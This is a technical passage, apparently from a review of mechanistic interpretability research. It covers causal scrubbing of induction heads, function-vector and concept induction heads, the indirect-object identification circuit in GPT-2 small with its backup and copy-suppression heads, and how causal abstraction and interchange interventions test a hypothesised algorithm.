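None of these experiments tests whether the induction heads use only the information that the algorithm gives them. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) introduced a method designed for this kind of question. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations can be swapped between inputs without changing the behaviour. For example, if a key depends only on the preceding token, taking everything else that feeds into the key from another text should make no difference. The experimenter makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

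The team applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. They selected predictions on web text where the current token was of a kind that often makes induction useful. The model's loss on these was 0.160. When the two induction heads received a different, randomly chosen text, the loss rose to 0.213. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this increase that it avoids:

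$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

where *L* is the loss after all the swaps. A loss of 0.170 would therefore count as 81% recovered.

The first hypothesis was the simple algorithm. The induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and their keys depend only on what the previous-token head copies from one position back. All other inputs to the induction heads came from the other text. This recovered just 35%. The team then refined the hypothesis several times, testing the queries, keys and values separately and together:

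| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: the simple algorithm | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1: adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2: queries and keys may use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3: leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4: as 2, but three heads feeding the queries act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
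| 5: as 4, with two modes for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The joint score is always close to the product of the three separate scores. For the first hypothesis, the product is 51% × 79% × 90% = 36%. Moderate errors in the three parts therefore combine into a large overall error.

The first refinement was needed because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes the token's vector in a predictable way, and the later layer can rely on the changed vector. The second refinement allowed for longer matches. If "lamp river" occurred earlier, the final "lamp river" can match on both words, which is better evidence of a repeat than "river" alone.

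Hypotheses 3 and 4 addressed a problem with the test. Three first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. Since first-layer heads read only the tokens' starting vectors, attending to an earlier copy of "river" has the same result as attending to the current one. But the swaps gave these heads attention patterns from another text, where the copies were in different places. This lowered the score even though the hypothesis was nearly right about what the heads contribute. Hypothesis 3 fixed the problem by leaving these heads and the previous-token head alone, but that made it less specific. Hypothesis 4 recovered a little less but made a definite claim about the three heads.

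The fifth hypothesis dealt with exceptions to the previous-token head's usual behaviour. After "a" or "an", for instance, the head tends to attend two tokens back. The team sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and swapped attention patterns only within each group. They acknowledged that this was still too crude, since different kinds of exceptions lead to different attention patterns.

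These results suggest that the two-variable model's main error is in the rule for *P*. The values that the head copies depend almost entirely on the token at the matched position, as the rule for *C* implies, but the match depends on several recent tokens and on more heads than the simple circuit includes. The experiments provide less evidence about what the heads compute from these inputs, because the hypotheses specify only which inputs matter. The evidence that the heads match and copy still comes mainly from the weights and the repeated random sequences.

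### Few-shot tasks and function vectors

The claim about in-context learning has held up less well in larger models, partly because researchers use the term for two things. Olsson and colleagues measured the fall in loss over a long text. Many others mean few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task followed by a new case for the model to solve. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", the model should answer "slow". Neither "fast" nor "slow" occurs earlier in the prompt, so the simple algorithm has nothing to match or copy.

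*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs encode the task as a whole, such as "give the opposite". To find FV heads, researchers average each head's output over prompts for a task, then insert that average into the model as it processes prompts with shuffled example answers. A head's FV score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.

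Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector (FV) score in each of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But FV heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on FV score. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

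When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top FV heads, few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell only about as much as when they ablated random heads. Ablating FV heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, however, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, but Olsson and colleagues' result does not extend to few-shot learning in large models.

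Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, may still help models acquire function vectors (FVs). In the Pythia models, which have public snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many FV heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose, and no head shifted from FV to induction. However, some FV heads never had high induction scores, and Yin and Steinhardt have not tested whether FV heads still develop when induction heads are prevented from forming.

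### Copying tokens and copying words

Even for copying, larger models have a second mechanism. Olsson and colleagues noticed that some induction heads in their 13-billion-parameter model also worked on approximate matches. One attended to the corresponding word in another language, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. They proposed that such heads might run a more general version of the algorithm that matches and copies similar items as well as identical ones.

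Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that the heads that copy whole words are largely separate from those that copy single tokens. They looked for word-copying heads using words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may read as "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched a head's output at the position just before the word and measured the probability of the *second* token, "ax", one step later. A head that copies only the next token should not affect that probability. The heads with the largest effects, which the paper calls concept induction heads, tended to attend to the end of the earlier word, where models often store its meaning. Token induction heads attended to the next token, as the simple algorithm predicts. The top heads for copying words and for copying tokens hardly overlapped, though a few heads did some of both.

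The team then mean-ablated each group in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models saw a list of ten words and had to continue a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise transformed the first. In Llama-2-7b, the effects were clearly different:

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
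| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy drops |

Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results of ablating token heads in Pythia were less clear. With 32 token induction heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. After the same ablation, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

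The row for English words is a natural example of the "or" rule from Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary network, since either group of heads can produce the output alone. The two-variable model describes well how transformers repeat arbitrary tokens verbatim, provided the rule for *P* allows matches on several tokens. For ordinary text in larger models, it describes one of at least two ways of producing the same output. It does not cover translation, where the copied item is a meaning, or few-shot tasks whose answer appears nowhere in the prompt.

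## How does GPT-2 small pick the indirect object?

The simple induction algorithm would get the Mary and John sentence wrong. At the final "to", it would find the earlier "to" in "went to the store" and predict "the". GPT-2 small usually favours "Mary", and Wang and colleagues proposed that it does so in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
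3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They studied this on sentences generated from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100 English first names. Every template joins the two names with "and", and the repeated name can come first or second. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The table lists the classes from the output backwards, which is roughly the order in which they discovered them.

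| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Copies the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Varies | Copies names when the Name Movers are missing |
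| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and of what position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went", the word after the first "John" | The same, by another route |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Supplies the keys that the Induction heads match |

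The "S" in S-Inhibition stands for the subject of the second clause, which is John.

### Copying the name

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the first that path patching identified, give the correct name an average attention of 0.59. If they copy whatever name they attend to, then the more a head attends to a name, the more it should raise that name's score. Over 500 sentences, the correlation between attention and the increase in score was above 0.81.

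Wang and colleagues then checked whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and calculated what each head would add to the logits if it attended only to that position. For all three heads, the name itself was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the scores of the names they attend to. When the team reversed the sign of these heads' outputs and repeated the copying test, the heads scored 98%. The team speculated that these heads might hedge the model's predictions, since a less confident model has a lower loss when it is wrong.

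In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a more general explanation for head 10.7 by studying it on ordinary web text. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the model might first predict "love" again, and suppressing "love" makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head's output that did not fit this description, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. In the IOI task, the Name Movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so head 10.7 suppresses it. The three-step algorithm has no step for this suppression, which seems to be a general behaviour of the model that happens to work against the right answer here.

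### Two signals that steer the Name Movers

The Name Movers can copy either name, so the model's answer depends on which one they attend to. Their queries depend on heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four heads to those queries, using activations from prompts with three unrelated names. The Name Movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads therefore normally reduce the Name Movers' attention to the first "John".

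They do this while attending little to the first "John" themselves. About half of their attention (0.51 on average) goes to the second "John". They could be passing on either a name or a position, which is where the two rival accounts from the opening section differ.

To separate the two signals, the team built prompts in which they vary independently. They saved the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads on each prompt, inserted them all into the run on the original sentence and measured the logit difference. The table adapts their six conditions to the example sentence, whose names appear in the order Mary, John, John.

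| Names in the counterfactual prompt | Token signal (which name is repeated) | Position signal (where it first appeared) | Logit difference after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | Random | Original | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Inverted | Original | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | Original | Inverted | −0.99 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | Random | Inverted | −1.96 |
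| Mary, John, Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

The prompt with the names John, Mary, John separated the two accounts in the opening section. After this patch the model preferred "John", so the heads pass on more than a name. They also pass on more than a position, since changing the name from John to Mary while keeping the original position signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77.

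Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum describes all six results fairly well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\mathrm{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\mathrm{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, a random or the inverted name. For the names John, Mary, John, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, while the measured value is −0.99. The team reported a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal, and neither seems to override the other.

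### Where the position signal comes from

Wang and colleagues next used path patching to find which heads influence the S-Inhibition heads. The influence comes mainly through the S-Inhibition heads' values, which they read mostly at the second "John". Four earlier heads had a significant effect through these values. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after the first "John", the usual pattern for induction heads.

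To test whether these heads behave the same way outside the IOI task, the team ran the model on random sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the previous occurrence of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that occurrence, and they raised that token's score. Heads 2.2 and 4.11, which affect the answer through the Induction heads' keys, attended most to the preceding token. The team also looked for heads that influence the Induction heads' queries, as pointer arithmetic would require, but found no significant effect, so GPT-2 small seems to rely on shifted keys in the IOI task.

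The remaining three heads in these classes, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, are less clear-cut. They affect the answer through the S-Inhibition heads' keys, and their attention is spread over several words. Head 0.10 did not attend to repeats in the random sequences. On web text it mostly attends to the current word, but when that word is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence.

An induction head normally copies the word it attends to, which here would be "went" and would not help the model choose between Mary and John. But because the head attends to the word after the first "John", it could also pass on where that "John" was. To test this, Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads from prompts with an altered position signal. The logit difference dropped by at least 88% of the drop they saw when they patched the S-Inhibition heads directly.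 With prompts that had different names in the same positions, the drop was less than 8% as large as with direct patching.

This is strong evidence that the position signal comes from these two classes and the token signal does not. The S-Inhibition heads may read the name from the second "John", which they already attend to. The team did not establish how the Induction heads encode a position, and did not check in the weights whether the Duplicate Token heads copy positional information.

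### Removing a position instead of a name

The second step of the three-step algorithm removes the name that occurs twice, and the causal model in the opening section has a variable for that name. If the S-Inhibition heads carried only that variable, the patch from John, Mary, John would have changed nothing. The algorithm gives the right outputs on ordinary IOI sentences, but its middle variable is wrong, or at least incomplete. A more accurate model would have one variable for the position to avoid and another for the name to avoid, both influencing where the Name Movers attend.

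It is also unclear how the signal represents position. Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition heads from prompts with extra words at the start, which moved every name but kept the distance between the two occurrences of "John". The logit difference hardly changed (3.57 compared with 3.56), so the signal does not depend on absolute position. They expected the signal to represent mostly the distance between the two occurrences, but did not vary that distance and called the question one of the most interesting for future work.

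Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence for a simpler answer, that the signal only encodes which side of "and" the repeated name first appeared on. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large learned set, that people can try to interpret. In layer 5, three such directions notably affected the logit difference. All three were active on repeated words that had appeared earlier just before or just after "and".

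Kissane and colleagues then tested the idea without using the autoencoder. They patched the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" in two ways:

- From prompts with other names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zero-ablating these outputs counts as 0%.
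- From prompts that only replaced "and" with "alongside". The model kept 43%.

The distance between the occurrences therefore matters little. The result for "alongside" also counts against the idea that the signal simply marks a name as the first or second in the sentence, since replacing "and" doesn't change the order of the names. Wang and colleagues could not have seen this in their sentences, because all their templates have "and" between the names.

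The model therefore differs from the three-step algorithm more than it first seemed to. The algorithm would work for a list of any length, as long as only one name is left at the end. A signal with two values, "before *and*" and "after *and*", can only distinguish two names. The token signal might help with longer lists, but it is the weaker of the two signals. Wang and colleagues also found that the model chooses the wrong name much more often when both names are repeated, as a later section discusses.

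### The backup heads

Several heads in the circuit seem to do the same job, so Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once to check for others they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail.

When the team repeated the path patching without the Name Movers, other heads made the largest direct contributions to the answer instead. Head 10.7, which normally lowers the right name's score, now raised it slightly. The team chose eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, and called them Backup Name Movers. The team acknowledged that this choice was somewhat arbitrary.

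The eight heads differ from one another. Before the ablation, four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) already behaved much like Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both. Head 11.2 favoured the first "John", and 9.7 attended to the second "John" and lowered its score.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with their own prompts. Removing the Name Movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, they removed the Name Movers again but held the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backups' response grew gradually as the team removed more of the Name Movers.

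McDougall and colleagues found a mechanism in the weights that partly explains how the backup heads respond when the Name Movers are missing. When a Name Mover copies a name into the residual stream, it changes the queries of later heads so that backup heads attend less to that name and negative heads attend more. Without the Name Movers, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it, while the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation to the negative heads. The backup heads do not seem to respond mainly to the part of the signal that encodes the predicted word, and it is not known what else they respond to.

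On this account, the backups respond to the Name Movers even when nothing has been ablated. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this idea in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by changing an earlier component's signal in small steps. Most of the later components they examined responded linearly, whereas a true reserve would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then switch on. This suggests a fixed connection that is already active in the intact model. Their main experiments used true-or-false questions in four larger models. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly, and all seven worked against the change. The other three did not respond linearly, so the explanation may not cover every backup head.

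*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) adds that on more varied text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation, so the two classes may differ more in degree than in kind. Wang and colleagues suggested that compensation arises from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. Dropout is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in models trained without it.

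### Completeness and minimality

When everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10. The circuit therefore keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference, although later re-tests show that this figure depends heavily on the method. The backup heads show why a good faithfulness score does not guarantee a complete explanation. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. Each is perfectly faithful alone, but an explanation that mentions only one leaves out half of the mechanism.

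Wang and colleagues therefore introduced two more criteria. Let *F(C)* be the average logit difference of the circuit *C*, *F(M)* that of the full model, and *K* any set of heads within the circuit. The circuit is complete if removing *K* has similar results in the circuit and in the model, so that the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every choice of *K*. In the example of the two identical circuits, let *C* be one of them and *K* all of its heads. Removing *K* leaves the circuit empty, but the model still answers correctly through the other circuit, so the score is large.

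Minimality requires that the circuit contain no irrelevant heads. For every head *v*, there must be some set *K* of other heads such that removing *v* in addition to *K* makes a difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Choosing *K* well matters because redundancy can hide a head's effect. For instance, after the other three S-Inhibition heads are removed, removing head 8.10 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24.

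Every head passed the minimality test, but some only narrowly. Removing backup head 11.9 changed the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1% of the full model's value, even though the team had already removed nearly all the other heads that write names. The test also measures only the size of the change, not its direction. Removing head 9.6 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11 when the other two Name Movers were already gone.

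Completeness was harder to establish. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets *K*, so the team sampled them in three ways. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to maximise the score, found sets that scored up to 3.09. That is almost as large as the model's logit difference, so the circuit no longer matched the model well after these removals. One of these sets consisted of two Name Movers, two Induction heads and a Previous Token head. Because such sets mix several classes, the team could not tell from them what the circuit was missing.

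The team also compared the circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which had no backup heads, negative heads or any of the three heads with unclear attention patterns. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's differed by 0.46, so the simpler circuit was more faithful. But tests on random sets and whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, which is the main evidence that the additional heads improve the explanation. Under the greedy search, however, both circuits did about equally badly.

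Gong and colleagues looked more closely at one case, the removal of the Name Movers. They measured how far each circuit's response to this removal differed from the full model's:

| Circuit | Difference from the full model's response |
|---|---|
| Main circuit before adding backups | 0.47 |
| Wang and colleagues' documented circuit | 0.30 |
| Main circuit plus eight heads chosen by Gong and colleagues' method | 0.24 |

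The method ranks heads by how much their effect grows when the Name Movers are removed. The improvement over the documented circuit is modest, and another ranking, which favoured heads with large effects after the removal, reached 0.18. The original backup heads account for part of the missing response, but a better list probably exists.

### What the study left unexplained

All 26 components are attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running normally when they tested the circuit, so the 87% includes whatever those layers contribute. Removing any single MLP layer except the first had little effect. But when the team removed every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The later MLP layers matter together, and neither the circuit nor the three-step algorithm describes what they do.

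McDougall and colleagues' work has improved our understanding of the negative heads, but why models develop them remains uncertain. Suppressing careless copying and reducing overconfidence are both possible reasons. Head 10.7 does make GPT-2 small less overconfident, but this could be a side effect of suppressing copies.

The biggest gap in the algorithm is how the S-Inhibition heads find the second "John", although the team explains how the model uses the information there. To use the position signal at that word, these heads have to attend there from the final "to". The team found a few heads that influence this attention through the keys, but none with a significant direct effect on the queries.

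## How is an algorithm written as a causal model and tested?

The three-step IOI algorithm wrongly predicted that a patch would not change GPT-2 small's answer. The theory of causal abstraction turns this kind of comparison between prediction and behaviour into a general test. Geiger and colleagues (2021) describe three stages: researchers write their hypothesis as a causal model, search for an alignment between its variables and parts of the network, and then check by experiment that each part has the same effects as its variable.

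### When a small model describes a large one

An alignment assigns each variable of the high-level causal model its own group of activations. The groups cannot overlap, and some activations may belong to no group. The alignment also has a translation rule for each group, which maps each pattern of activations to a value of the high-level variable. Together, the rules convert a complete state of the network into a complete state of the causal model.

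The causal model is a constructive abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In one, the experimenter forces a group of activations to certain values, lets the network compute the rest and translates the final state. In the other, the experimenter translates the intervention first, forces the high-level variable to the corresponding value and computes the rest with the causal model's own rules. In symbols,

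$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{i}) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the state of the network after intervention *i*, τ translates states, ω translates interventions, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the causal model after the translated intervention. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a translation.

In practice, researchers derive the translation rules by running the network and the causal model on the same inputs. In the example of adding three numbers, *S*₁ is 9 for the inputs (4, 5, 6), so the aligned group's activations on that input stand for 9. Inserting them into any other run must then have the same effect as setting *S*₁ to 9 in the causal model. If two inputs produced identical activations but different values of *S*₁, the alignment would fail before any intervention. These rules only cover activations that occur on some input, so setting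 a group to zero usually has no translation. Researchers therefore test the hypothesis with interchange interventions instead.

The network may contain connections that the causal model lacks. Geiger and colleagues point out that the activations aligned with *S*₁ = *x* + *y* may also depend on *z*, as long as this information about *z* does not affect the output. A probe, which is a small model trained to read information from activations, might detect *z* there and wrongly suggest that the network uses this information, but an interchange intervention would show that it does not.

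### Reducing a network to a smaller model

Researchers can also start from the network and derive a causal model. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment breaks down into three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They illustrate this with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden units:

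$$y_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) \qquad y_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1) \qquad y_3 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

The output is half the sum of the three hidden units. For the inputs 3 and 5, the hidden units are 0, 2 and 8, so the output is 5. At most one of the first two units is above zero, and its value is the difference between the inputs. Adding this difference to the inputs' total and halving the result gives the larger input.

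| Operation | What is left between input and output | Value for 3 and 5 | Rule for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ | 0, 2, 8 | $\frac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3)$ |
| Ignore $y_3$ | $y_1$ and $y_2$ | 0, 2 | $\frac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$ |
| Merge $y_1$ and $y_2$ | One variable that holds a pair | (0, 2) | The same |
| Merge the values of the pair | "Is the first number larger?" | No | $x_1$ if yes, $x_2$ if no |

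Ignoring $y_3$ preserves its influence, because the output rule now takes the total directly from the inputs. Merging $y_1$ and $y_2$ also loses no information. The last operation loses information, since (2, 0) and (7, 0) both become "yes".

The final model, the yes/no model, is the program most people would write for this task, and it gives the right output for every input. Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction of the network, but it fails an interchange intervention. For the inputs 5 and 3, the first two hidden units are 2 and 0. If we insert these values into the run on 3 and 5, the network computes half of 2 + 0 + 8, which is still 5. In the yes/no model, the same intervention changes the variable from "no" to "yes", so it outputs the first number, 3. The model that keeps the pair correctly predicts 5.

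The last step merges the values incorrectly. The yes/no variable records which number is larger, but the network ignores this and uses the size of the gap. If we instead merge all pairs with the same sum, (0, 2) and (2, 0) both become a gap of 2. The model then outputs half the sum of the gap and the two inputs, and it passes the test. For example, the inputs 1 and 9 have a gap of 8. Inserting the values of their first two hidden units into the run on 3 and 5 makes the network output 8, as the gap model predicts, while the yes/no model predicts no change.

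Merging values is still useful when it only discards differences that do not matter. Geiger and colleagues borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. For the maximum network, the pair is too detailed, like "crimson", while the yes/no variable leaves out something the output depends on.

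### Forcing a carry in an addition

Mueller and colleagues illustrate a single interchange intervention with two-digit addition. Their causal model is the method taught in school. A carry variable is 1 if the last digits add to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer comes from the last digits of the two numbers, and the rest of the answer is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry. The base input, the prompt to be completed, is 17 + 25, and the counterfactual input is 30 + 47.

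1. Run the causal model on 30 + 47. The last digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
2. Run the causal model on 17 + 25 and force the carry to 0. The last digit of the answer is still 2, but the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The answer changes from 42 to 32.
3. Run the network on 30 + 47 and save the activations aligned with the carry.
4. Run the network on 17 + 25, overwrite the same activations with the saved ones, and check whether it answers 32.

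The number 32 is the right answer to neither sum, so the network would be unlikely to produce it if the activations carried something else. Other answers would suggest a different variable:

| What the patched activations carry | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 42 |
| The carry | 32 |
| The last digit of the answer | 47 |
| The carry and the last digit | 37 |
| The whole answer | 77 |

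This example shows how the test works and is not a measured result. Mueller and colleagues found weak evidence for a carry variable in the language models they examined.

The pair of inputs must suit the hypothesis. With 36 + 47 as the counterfactual input, the carry would be 1 in both sums, so the causal model would predict no change. Multiple-choice questions raise a problem similar to the one with names and positions in the IOI task. A model might first find the position of the right option and then look up its letter. If the options always have the letters A to D in order, the position and the letter change together. Mueller and colleagues therefore also use counterfactual inputs with random letters. Suppose the right answer is option D, the last of four, in the base input, and option R, the second of four, in the counterfactual input. Forcing the position variable should then give "B",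 the second letter in the base input, whereas forcing the answer variable should give "R".

### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful test could be a coincidence, but testing every case is only possible for small problems. Geiger and colleagues test every case for a task with four shapes as input, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The algorithm has one variable for each comparison. Even with only 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 interchange interventions on each variable alone and 531,441 on both at once, using a separate counterfactual input for each variable.

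For language models, researchers test a sample and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network and the causal model give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,\,c)\, \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\, \mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b) \,\right]$$

Here *D* is the set of pairs of a base input *b* and a counterfactual input *c*. The first term in the brackets is the network's output on *b* with the activations $\Pi_X$ set to the values they have on *c*. The second is the causal model's output on *b* with the variable *X* set to the value it has on *c*. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and counterfactual inputs were always identical, no intervention would change anything, and IIA would only measure how often the network and the algorithm agree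 on ordinary inputs.

IIA is a weaker test than the definition of constructive abstraction, because it compares only outputs, while the definition requires every variable to match. The choice of pairs also affects the score. Mueller and colleagues exclude pairs where the network answers either prompt wrongly, so their scores are evidence only about how a network gets answers right. They also note that with random pairs of sums, forcing the carry should change the answer only about half the time. A patch with no effect would therefore score about 50%.

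### Finding a variable that is spread over many units

Variables usually share units in a network, with each variable corresponding to a direction in activation space. Swapping the values of individual units then changes parts of several variables at once. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network with this property. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit contains a mixture of both.

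Suppose we hypothesize that a variable holds the first input. The base input is (0, 1) and the counterfactual input is (1, 0). Setting the variable to 1 in the base run makes both inputs 1, so the causal model predicts "true".

| Run | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 | False |
| Counterfactual input (1, 0) | 0.94 | −0.34 | False |
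| Base, with the first unit swapped | 0.94 | 0.94 | False |
| Base, with the right direction swapped | 1.28 | 0.60 | True |

Swapping the first unit fails, even though the network contains the variable exactly as hypothesized. The swap succeeds if the experimenter rotates the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, replaces the first coordinate and then restores the rotation.

In this example the angle is known. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for learning the rotation when it is not. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe the swap as an operation on a subspace, a set of *k* directions at right angles to each other. If the rows of the matrix *R* are these directions, the new hidden vector is

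$$h' = h_b + R^{\top}\left(R\,h_c - R\,h_b\right)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the hidden vectors on the base and counterfactual inputs. The formula removes what the base vector contains along the chosen directions and inserts what the counterfactual vector contains there. Everything at right angles to these directions stays the same. In the example, *R* has a single row, (0.94, −0.34).

DAS starts with random directions. For each pair of inputs, it performs the swap and compares the network's output with the causal model's output after the corresponding intervention. IIA is hard to optimise with gradient descent because each test either passes or fails. DAS therefore minimises cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network assigns more probability to the output the causal model predicts. Training changes only the directions and leaves the network's weights fixed. Researchers choose the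 number of directions in advance and measure IIA on examples not used for training.

A linear probe also learns directions, but it is trained to predict the variable's value from the activations, while DAS looks for directions that have the variable's effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues report that the weights of a network trained on the task with pairs of shapes did not show which algorithm it used, but that DAS found a rotation under which the algorithm with two comparisons was a constructive abstraction of the network.

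DAS can only find variables that correspond to directions in the network's activation space. The theory also allows reversible nonlinear transformations, but a more flexible search can more easily fit a wrong algorithm to the network.

### Why a score below 100% is hard to interpret

Constructive abstraction either holds or does not, and real networks almost never satisfy it exactly. Approximate abstraction instead measures how closely a network fits the causal model. According to Geiger and colleagues, this requires three choices: how to compare two states, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) checks whether the outputs are equal and averages the results.

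These choices can greatly affect the result. For example, a coarse model of addition might round both numbers down to a multiple of ten before adding them. For 17 + 25 it gives 10 + 20 = 30, while the true answer, 42, rounds down to 40. The model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits produce a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. Geiger and colleagues use a model of this kind and calculate an average error of 4.5. The largest error is 10, and the model is exactly right in 55% of cases. None of these figures shows that the model is wrong only when there is a carry, and every time there is one.

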